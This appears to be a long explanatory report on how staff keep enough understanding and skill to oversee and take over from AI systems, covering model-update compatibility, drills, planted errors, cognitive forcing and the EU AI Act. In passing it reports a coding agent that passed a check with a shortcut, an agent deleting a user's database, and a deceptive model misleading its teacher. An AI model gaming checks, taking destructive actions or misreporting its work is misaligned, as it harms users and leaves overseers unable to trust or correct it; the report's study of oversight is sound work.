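Players earned more when a single description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Inconsistent errors were also harder to learn. Players still learned when Marvin was wrong about only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the problem group and always right about all other objects. When it was also wrong about 15 per cent of those other objects, players hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice even late in the game.

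Players' caution may explain part of that last result. When Marvin's errors were scattered everywhere, accepting its answer outside the problem group earned only 1 cent on average, so a player who kept pressing the button gave up very little. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the worst-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which may also have excluded some who tried and failed to learn. Players found out after every round whether they had chosen well, but a feed's operators may never find out that the AI misjudged a post, so they would probably learn more slowly.

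People who know an AI's weaknesses can sometimes prevent its errors as well as catch them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted faults in the AI. One fault made it stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could lure enemies out of that corner first. Developers who already know such a pattern can also tell users about it, which spares them serious mistakes. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such information "behavior descriptions". *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that researchers have done little to compare different patterns of error.

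### How a better model can make a team worse

What people learn about an AI can go out of date when its developer updates it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps accepting its predictions for those patients without checking them.

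The researchers measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 85, but both are right on only 70.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

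Compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. Staff who had learned exactly when to trust the old model no longer check the ten cases that the new model gets wrong.

Under Marvin's payments, these staff would accept 80 right answers per hundred cases with the old model and earn $3.20. If they behaved the same way after the update, they would accept 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones and earn $1.20. They would also keep using the button for 15 cases that the new model gets right. Once they had learned the new pattern perfectly, they could earn $3.40, or 20 cents more than before the update. It would therefore take them a thousand cases to recover the $2.00 lost on every hundred they handled with an outdated mental model.

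Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of loss among real players. Halfway through a game of 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For some players, the update only removed errors (Marvin might go from being wrong about all blue squares to being wrong about only small ones), and they earned more than they would have without it. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, and they earned less than they would have without it. Their performance settled again once they had relearned the pattern, so a company that rarely updates its AI may lose little, but staff may never have time to catch up if the updates come every week.

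### Training a model to avoid new errors

Developers usually train a new model only to match the correct answers, without giving extra weight to the cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The larger sets produced better models, but compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Few real updates involve such a large increase in training data, so typical scores may be higher.

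The researchers then changed what the training penalised. A model learns by reducing its "loss", a number that grows as it gives less probability to the correct answer. They added a second term:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old model got right

If λ is 0, training ignores the old model. If λ is 2, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts three times as much as any other mistake. Developers could also train the new model to imitate the old one on every case, but it would copy the old model's errors.

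Raising λ barely reduced accuracy until the researchers pushed for high compatibility. In the example with 100 cases, a developer might find a version that is right on 84, including 78 of the original 80. That is one fewer right answer than the other update gives, but staff who hadn't yet noticed the change would earn $2.80 instead of $1.20.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that other researchers have limited the share of new errors, or kept the old model running and chosen between the two models' answers. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes adapting each update to the individual user. On average, this balanced accuracy and compatibility better, but the results varied widely. Personalised updates would suit a doctor working alone better than a team of operators, who could no longer warn one another about the system's weaknesses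 if each had a different version.

### Language models that change under their users

A company that rents a language model can't choose how its supplier trains the next version, and it often can't keep the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a business that has to replace the model behind its products about every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first move to a new version took a couple of months at a company called Tursio.

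In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much changes in such a move. They put 900 test questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
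|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains changes in both directions, so a manager who saw only the average would miss most of them. When Xu and Wu shuffled the labels to see how many changes their method would find by chance, it found essentially none. But they deliberately chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so a smaller share of routine requests would probably change. The drop in how well the models followed instructions also almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice such differences, but a program that expects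 an exact format could fail.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Its results for an older pair of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, can be compared directly with the compatibility score. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7 per cent of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, a compatibility of 0.933.

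Operators would cope better if they knew in advance which correct answers an update would make wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' probabilities. No sign worked best for every task or every update. A person would be unlikely to check some of the answers that were lost. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of the Qwen model chose the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, and its successor chose the howler monkey. In a first demonstration, some signs were good enough to be used to send risky questions back to the old model, but this requires access to the models' internal numbers and a working copy of the old version.

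Keeping the same model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studied a Claude model that its maker promises not to change without renaming it. One of the study's measures still halved between June and August, while a related one stayed the same. The paper attributes such changes to the software that runs the model, which customers can't keep from changing.

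These studies show that what operators have learned could go out of date, and the experiment with Marvin gives a reason to expect this to hurt. But the studies compared models' answers and did not test the people who use the models, so they did not measure how well an operator could predict a language model before and after an update.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may also be able to learn behaviour that seems strange at first. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

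They represented each idea, or concept, as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers recorded its activity along the best continuation (z⁺) and along worse ones (z⁻), then looked for the simplest v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The product v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present, so v represents something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of than the alternatives. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and this requirement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped about a quarter of the rest because patterns from human games explained them too well.

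Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

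In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to give up its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards.

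A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the study in effect tested whether players could predict the system. Its results are encouraging but weak. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The players may simply have learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The players were also among the best in the world at chess. An operator who barely knows how to judge a post would probably learn much less from a few unexplained examples.

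### Models that teach people about themselves

Been Kim, who helped run the chess study, has since proposed that the model itself do this teaching. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which a language model works out what a person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them form a better mental model of the LLM. The LLM would offer help without being asked, and both sides would adjust over many turns.

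Suppose a new operator of the feed has asked about comments several times but never about reports. The AI could show the operator posts A and B and ask which would come first if the comment weight rose from 5 to 15. If the operator got it wrong, the AI could work through the effect of the report penalty and then ask about another pair. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success by whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new cases, or whether they do better at the task they wanted help with.

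They give only hypothetical examples and report no experiment. They also concede that models often can't explain their own behaviour accurately, that a conversation can miss important behaviour, and that a deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching. For high-stakes safety work, they think examining the network directly may be more suitable. Inaccurate explanations are a less serious problem if the quiz uses the system's real decisions. An operator who predicts that A will come first and then sees B first in the feed has learned something true about the system, even if the AI's explanation is wrong.

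### What Google's operators learned about cooling

Google has briefly documented one case in which staff learned from an AI that controls machinery. In 2016 it gave the operators of its data centres a system that recommended cooling settings. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that operators said they had learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. But the operators also found it too much work to carry out the recommendations, and asked whether the AI could make similar savings without manual work.

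Google then let the AI control the cooling. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Over nine months its improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, remarked that rules don't get better over time as the AI does. It also found methods that surprised the staff, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than usual.

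Google did not report any test of what the operators had learned, before or after the change. Bainbridge's argument suggests that they will learn less from watching the AI than they did from carrying out its recommendations by hand. The AI's behaviour also changes as it improves, so the operators need to keep updating their knowledge of it.

### Does predictable behaviour mean worse decisions?

Making a system's behaviour easy to learn may mean giving up its best actions. AlphaZero's bishop move was strong, but a world-class player missed it. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar tension in another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the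 deeper layers that drive its stronger play. People might still be able to learn to predict its moves, but they would have fewer familiar ideas to work with.

The value of predictability depends on whether a person can act on it. Suppose one version of Marvin, with the same payments as before, is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors follow no pattern. The player's best policy is to accept everything, which earns $2.00 per hundred objects. Suppose another version is right only 80 per cent of the time, but all its errors are on small circles. A player who has learned this uses the button for small circles and earns $3.20. The unpredictable version would have to be right 96 per cent of the time to match that. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* similarly suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate.

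The result reverses if nobody checks individual decisions. Without a player to catch its errors, the predictable version earns nothing, while the more accurate one still earns $2.00. Shopee's search tries thousands of combinations of weights in each round, too many for an operator to step in on each one, so making every choice predictable would reduce performance without helping anyone.

The operators of such a system still need to know what it will never do and what will happen when they switch it off. Google's cooling AI may choose settings that surprise them, but only within limits, some of which the operators define. When they leave AI control, the cooling returns to the rules each site already used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google gave up some energy savings by starting with narrow limits. They expected to widen the limits as the technology matured, and after each change the operators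 would have to relearn what the system might do.

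## Which working practices keep staff able to take over?

Switching off Google's cooling AI only helps if the operators can still run the plant under the old rules. Readable rules and regular behaviour help people understand a system but don't give them practice at running it. Companies can provide that practice, and can arrange the work so that people stay alert and form their own view before they see the AI's. Airlines, nuclear plants and airports have done some of this for decades, but most of what researchers propose for AI agents is untested.

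### Regular work without the automation

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, a small part of most flights. In its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encourages American airlines to let them do more. The FAA recommends that pilots occasionally fly a whole departure or arrival by hand, and perhaps a whole flight. The captain decides when this is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. The alert sets no required number of hours and advises airlines against setting one, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence.

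The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats this advice and warns that airlines can weaken pilots' skills by insisting on automation too often. Neither document is binding, but American training rules require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings, which the Air France crew failed to handle.

There is some evidence that recent practice matters. In a 2010 simulator study of 66 airline pilots, Ebbatson and colleagues found that performance was related to how much the pilots had recently flown by hand. The researchers did not assign how much each pilot flew by hand, so those who were good at it may have chosen to do it more.

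The kind of practice matters too. Steering by hand while a computer navigates would exercise the hand-eye skill that the pilots in Casner's study had largely kept, so the FAA's guidance counts navigation and mental calculation as part of manual flying. An engineer who types in the weights that an AI recommends for the social media feed also gets the less useful kind of practice. To practise the skill that matters, the engineer would have to choose the weights and predict their effects.

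Mitchell and colleagues propose that staff who work with AI agents regularly do the underlying task unaided, or rotate between doing it with and without assistance. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies come closest to testing rotation, but their results conflict, so a company that tries it should still measure how well staff perform without assistance.

### Requalification and drills

American nuclear operators have to prove repeatedly that they can still do the job. The table lists the main requirements from *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, with the test intervals as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) interprets them.

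| What operators must do | How often |
|---|---|
| Pass a written examination | Every two years |
| Pass an operating test | Every calendar year |
| Practise start-ups, shutdowns and major faults, such as loss of coolant or power | Every year |
| Practise other faults, such as the failure of an automatic control that affects the nuclear reaction | Every two years |
| Work as an operator | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |

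Nuclear plant operators can practise on a simulator that closely matches their own plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can let a training programme based on an analysis of the job replace the detailed list of exercises. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers, before returning to normal duty.

The shifts and the exercises maintain different kinds of knowledge. Working at least 56 to 60 hours on shift each quarter keeps operators familiar with the plant's current condition, but they may spend all that time watching a reactor run normally. In the simulator, they practise for events they may never meet on shift.

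Newer reactor rules, in the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, let each plant design its own programme for keeping operators in practice, subject to the NRC's approval. Operators must still take an examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails cannot work as an operator until they have retrained and passed. The requirements for existing plants may also change, as the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff in September 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

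These rules show that an industry can test takeover skills routinely, but not that one year is the right interval. Requalification may help explain why more automation didn't harm the crews in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, but the experiment had no crews without requalification for comparison.

The FAA also warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that these may not reveal their underlying skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. Landman and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 by training two small groups of pilots in a simulator. One group practised varied, unpredictable faults, and the other practised them in a predictable way. The first group later responded better to a fault that neither group expected. Predictable drills may also explain why practice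 with puzzling instruments had not helped Casner's pilots.

Google has held disaster exercises since 2006, and Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shuts down the company's servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. These drills test the software as much as the people. If an AI normally repairs such faults, staff will only practise watching it unless the company switches it off for the exercise.

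For the feed, a trainer could secretly cut the report penalty from 20 to 4 on a copy of the system, then ask an operator to find out why reports are rising. A wrong diagnosis would not harm users.

### Planted errors

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags, almost none of which contain a weapon. To keep screeners alert, many airports use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. The software then displays a message that the weapon was artificial, whether or not the screener spotted it.

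People miss rare things more often. In a laboratory experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In 2007 Wolfe's group partly remedied this with short bursts of practice that included many targets and immediate feedback, after which people did better when targets became rare again. These experiments support the practice of planting errors, although judging an AI's plan takes more than spotting an object in a picture.

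Planted errors also let a company measure attention that it otherwise couldn't see. Suppose an operator reviews 200 of an AI's decisions a day, and one decision in a thousand is wrong. About one real error comes up in a five-day week, so the company could need months to tell whether the operator is catching them. If the company plants four errors a day and the operator catches 14 of the 20 in a week, they are probably missing about three in ten real errors, provided the planted errors resemble the real ones.

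Mitchell and colleagues suggest using planted errors, which they call canaries, to test people who supervise AI agents. Someone who misses too many could take a break, move to other work or retrain. The company would have to make sure that a planted error never took effect, even if the operator approved it.

Finding a planted error can also be practice in diagnosis. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, Engelhardt (2026) describes giving physics students a simulation with a subtle fault, such as a force with the wrong sign, and grading their diagnosis. This is closer to a takeover than pressing "reject" is, because the student has to work out what went wrong. Engelhardt has used such exercises for years but offers no controlled data on how much students learn from them.

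### Fewer approvals and larger units of work

People pay less attention to each request when there are many. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept a computer's reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. Tired people choose the fastest way to get rid of a request, which for the clinicians meant ignoring the reminder and for users of AI agents tends to mean approving what the agent proposes.

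Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose asking for approval less often, and only for decisions that need human judgement. Software can check properties that don't need judgement, such as whether a weight is within its permitted range. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together for review.

Reviewing changes together can reveal effects that step-by-step approval would miss. Suppose an agent proposes to raise the feed's comment weight from 5 to 11 and lower its report penalty from 20 to 15. Either change alone leaves post A above post B, but both together put B above A. An operator who tested each change separately against the original settings would find both harmless.

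But reviewing finished work is safe only if the operator can undo it. Lemkin's agent deleted his database before he could review anything. For actions like that, Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent stop for explicit verification, perhaps offering several options instead of one to accept or reject.

Larger units may also let mistakes build up. Engelhardt cites interviews with 19 physics undergraduates, in which the productive users kept the AI to small steps and checked constantly, while those who relied on it too much accumulated false assumptions about their own simulations. A student learning a method may need smaller steps than an expert reviewing one. No study has compared larger and smaller units for people supervising agents over several months, so a company would have to find a suitable size by trial, preferably planting errors to see what reviewers miss.

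### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The AI's recommendation may sway even an alert reviewer. "Cognitive forcing" means designing the work so that people must think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose how to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate while keeping the flavour similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong.

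The researchers tried three forms of cognitive forcing. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, and could then change it. Others saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it to appear. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with either an explanation or a statement of the AI's confidence.

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they still sometimes did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a developer who chooses a design by user preference could easily pick the one that makes users check least. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy thinking hard, so the designs may be least effective for those who most need them.

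The experiment was short, and the participants had no professional responsibility for the meals. But people who priced apartments with a visible formula also seemed to benefit from making their own estimate first.

A prediction can serve the same purpose as a first decision. Engelhardt asks students to write down the rough size, sign and units of an answer before an agent calculates it. The software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, similarly advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before prompting an agent, try to predict what might fail, and occasionally solve a problem by hand. Both report what they do or recommend, without testing it. Engelhardt cites as a precedent reviews of research on calculators in schools, which found that calculators do no harm, and often help, when teachers deliberately maintain pupils' sense of number.

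Written predictions would also produce a record of operators' mental models. Before seeing an AI's forecast for a higher comment weight, an operator could write down the change they expect in comments, likes and reports. After a few months, the company could compare these predictions with what happened and see whether the operator was improving. At Tencent, where the business team already asks an agent to simulate each change, writing a prediction first would take only a few extra seconds.

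### Automation that hands work back

Designers can have the automation return a task to people at intervals, rather than relying on them to practise. Researchers call this adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested it in 1996 with a flight simulation. In three half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel while a computer monitored the engines, and they also had to notice when the computer missed a fault.

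In the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the computer's failures on the engine task. The computer then handed the task to some participants for ten minutes before taking it back. In one group everyone received the task, and in another only those who had been monitoring poorly did. Both groups caught significantly more failures once the computer resumed the task than they had before the handover.

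Ten minutes of work therefore improved people's monitoring for at least the rest of the experiment. The work probably reminded people what the engine readings looked like when nobody was handling them. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last for weeks, or whether a short handover would preserve a complicated skill such as tuning a feed.

Timing also matters more outside the laboratory, because a handover during an emergency would add to the operator's work. A company would therefore want to schedule handovers for quiet periods. The feed's AI could let a human team set the weights for one small country for a day each month. The team would get practice with real users, and its mistakes would affect fewer of them.

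### Supervising AI agents in a laboratory

To study what supervising agents involves in practice, Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test how well coding agents carry out ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all.

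That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's answer was close enough to pass. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer. With a different group of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result. People reviewing finished work may therefore need to check the method as well as the output.

Reading an AI system's full log is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. They recommend that developers show people a few signs that matter for the task instead of the whole log.

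The laboratory's lead researcher, referred to as Ryo, used a sign of this kind. When an agent analysed how flies walk, he first looked at a graph of the movements of the left and right front legs. These legs should move alternately, so any other pattern meant something had already gone wrong. But the graph could not reveal every error. If the agent passed data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label could be off by one frame while the graph still looked right.

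Ryo could use the graph because he knew how flies walk. This supports Passi and Singh's main argument that people can intervene in time only if they know what a system can do, can observe what it is doing and can control it. Companies often provide a pause button but neglect the knowledge needed to decide when to press it. The evidence comes from a team whose job was to find the agents' faults, so ordinary operators would probably catch fewer.

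Mitchell and colleagues give a longer inventory of ways to support people who supervise agents. Besides unaided work, planted errors and the other practices already described, it includes these:

| Proposed practice | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Breaks and shifts | Limit long sessions, and divide high-stakes supervision among several people |
| Tracking review time | Look for people who review faster while approving just as much |
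| Tracking questions | Check whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise |
| Auditing summaries | Compare the agent's account of its work with the log of its actions |
| Separating roles | Keep approval away from people who benefit when the answer is yes |

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these practices from earlier research on other kinds of work, but tracking questions is their own idea. They have not tested any of the practices on people supervising agents. They recommend combining several, and note that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired.

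### Time, surveillance and targets

All of these practices take time from the work the AI was supposed to speed up. Suppose an engineer produces five times as much with AI as without it. Working unaided for one day in ten would reduce output by 8 per cent, because nine days at five units and one day at one unit produce 46 units instead of 50. The loss grows as the AI improves, so a company will be most tempted to cancel the practice when its staff are using their skills least. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed takeover would do.

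Monitoring people's attention creates a different problem, because a record of how long someone took to approve each change is also available to their manager. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that a company could use the data in performance reviews. Staff who fear this may leave a page open for longer without reading it. Similarly, if a high catch rate for planted errors becomes a target, people may learn to recognise those errors instead of looking for real faults. A company could reduce both problems by using the results only to decide on breaks and training, and by regularly changing the errors it plants.

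Targets that reward speed can undo any of these practices. An operator judged by the number of changes they approve per day scores worse if they stop to make a prediction or open the log. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing such targets and rewarding careful review. Passi and Singh add that supervision needs its own hours and staff, and that companies should say in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access or require it to repeat the work. Otherwise, the person nominally in charge may be blamed for a failure they lacked the time and authority to prevent.

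### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and the safe running of power supplies. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
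- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments agreed that year in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The list does not include social media feeds, so Article 14 would not protect the understanding of the operator who ranks posts A and B. It does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so a company that used AI to track its overseers' attention might have to arrange oversight of that system too.

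The Act requires understanding but does not explicitly require anyone to maintain a skill. Neither article requires overseers to practise without the AI, or sets an interval for testing or retraining them. A regulator could reasonably argue that someone who has lost a skill no longer has the "necessary competence", but a company would have to work out for itself what that competence is and how to check it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules in general specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. An American reactor operator who works too few shifts has to go back under supervision, whereas an overseer under the AI Act could go years without doing the underlying work and break no explicit rule.

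## How much human understanding is enough, and is it worth the cost?

The AI Act leaves companies to work out for themselves what competence an overseer needs. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding of a task that lets a person still oversee an AI doing it. The minimum depends on the person's role, but always includes three abilities:

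- Verification means looking for errors in the AI's output instead of judging whether it sounds right. An operator of the social media feed would notice that reports had risen along with comments.
- Reconstruction means working out how a result came about, under time pressure and without the AI's summary. The operator would list the changes to the weights that could have put post B above post A.
- Boundary awareness means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and then stopping or calling for help.

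Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. An operator who can spot a bad ranking can switch the AI off, but can't repair it without being able to trace the cause.

The proposal requires less than full manual skill. A programmer may forget a language's syntax, but must know the assumptions behind the software and how it can fail. A doctor need not be able to diagnose patients unaided, but must be able to list the possible illnesses, spot contradictions and recognize when to escalate. The medical example suggests that the difference from full skill may be small, since a doctor who can list the likely illnesses without help has already done much of the diagnosis.

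The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* sets a stricter test: whether the person could still do the job without the AI. This is easier to check, but a company that applied it everywhere would pay to maintain many skills that people don't need to take over from the AI.

Lin and colleagues want companies to test staff with the AI switched off, for example by planting a bug and asking an engineer to diagnose it. If staff fail, the company should redesign the work, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. The proposal doesn't include a pass mark for any job.

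### Does oversight collapse all at once?

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of declining steadily. They reason that while an AI works, nobody notices what its supervisors have forgotten. This explains why a company might discover the loss suddenly, but the loss could still have been gradual, and the paper has no measurements that would show whether it was.

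Research on unused skills mostly describes a gradual loss. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimated that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. However, the skills all involved some physical movement, and averaging can make sudden losses look gradual if they happen to different people at different times.

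A gradual loss of skill can also look like a collapse. If a mistake at any of the five steps of a takeover spoils the whole attempt, an operator who gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 77 per cent of takeovers. At 80 per cent per step, success falls to 33 per cent, and at 60 per cent per step it falls to 8 per cent. Deadlines have a similar effect. An operator who slows from three hours to five over several years will at some point start missing a four-hour limit, even without any sudden loss of skill.

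Some mathematical models do contain a real threshold. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe how a person's skill, H, changes as they delegate a share D of their work:

rate of change of H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Both H and D run from 0 to 1. The first term represents learning, which requires practice and is very slow for someone with almost no skill left. The second represents forgetting. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, so each loss of skill encourages more delegation. In simulations, average skill settled at 0.59 when the AI's capability was 0.85 on the same scale, but at only 0.16 when that capability was 0.90.

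There is little evidence for this cliff. Park, Kim and Han set the forgetting rate in each field from a single observed decline, including the disputed one in Polish colonoscopy. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The average score fell only from 500 to 472 over two decades, so there was no collapse to compare with the prediction.

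*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows that fading skill need not produce a tipping point. In the paper's model, AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things, which draws some of them back to working unaided. The population tips into dependence only if fading skill has the stronger effect, and the shift is then hard to reverse. In one example, where a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1, most people adopt AI once its benefit reaches about 0.93 but return to unaided work only if that benefit drops to about 0.33.

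To look for a threshold in real staff, researchers could randomly assign operators different amounts of unaided practice over several months and measure each person's understanding. They would then remove the AI without warning and introduce a fault. With enough people at each level of understanding, the results would show whether success declines gradually or drops suddenly as understanding falls. The researchers should then retrain everyone, because Park, Kim and Han predict that people below the threshold would hardly recover, whereas under models of gradual decline they would.

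Two experiments contain parts of this design. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used the assistant did worse on these problems and skipped them more often. Comparing two groups can show harm, but not the shape of the decline. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier scores overstated what they could do alone. An experiment with many cost levels could show the full shape of the decline.

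### Skills that nobody misses

People have given up many skills without harm. Few programmers can write the machine code that runs their programs, and few accountants can add a long column of figures by hand as fast as their predecessors could. They spend the time on more useful work. A company that made its staff practise every task a machine now does would waste much of what the machine saves.

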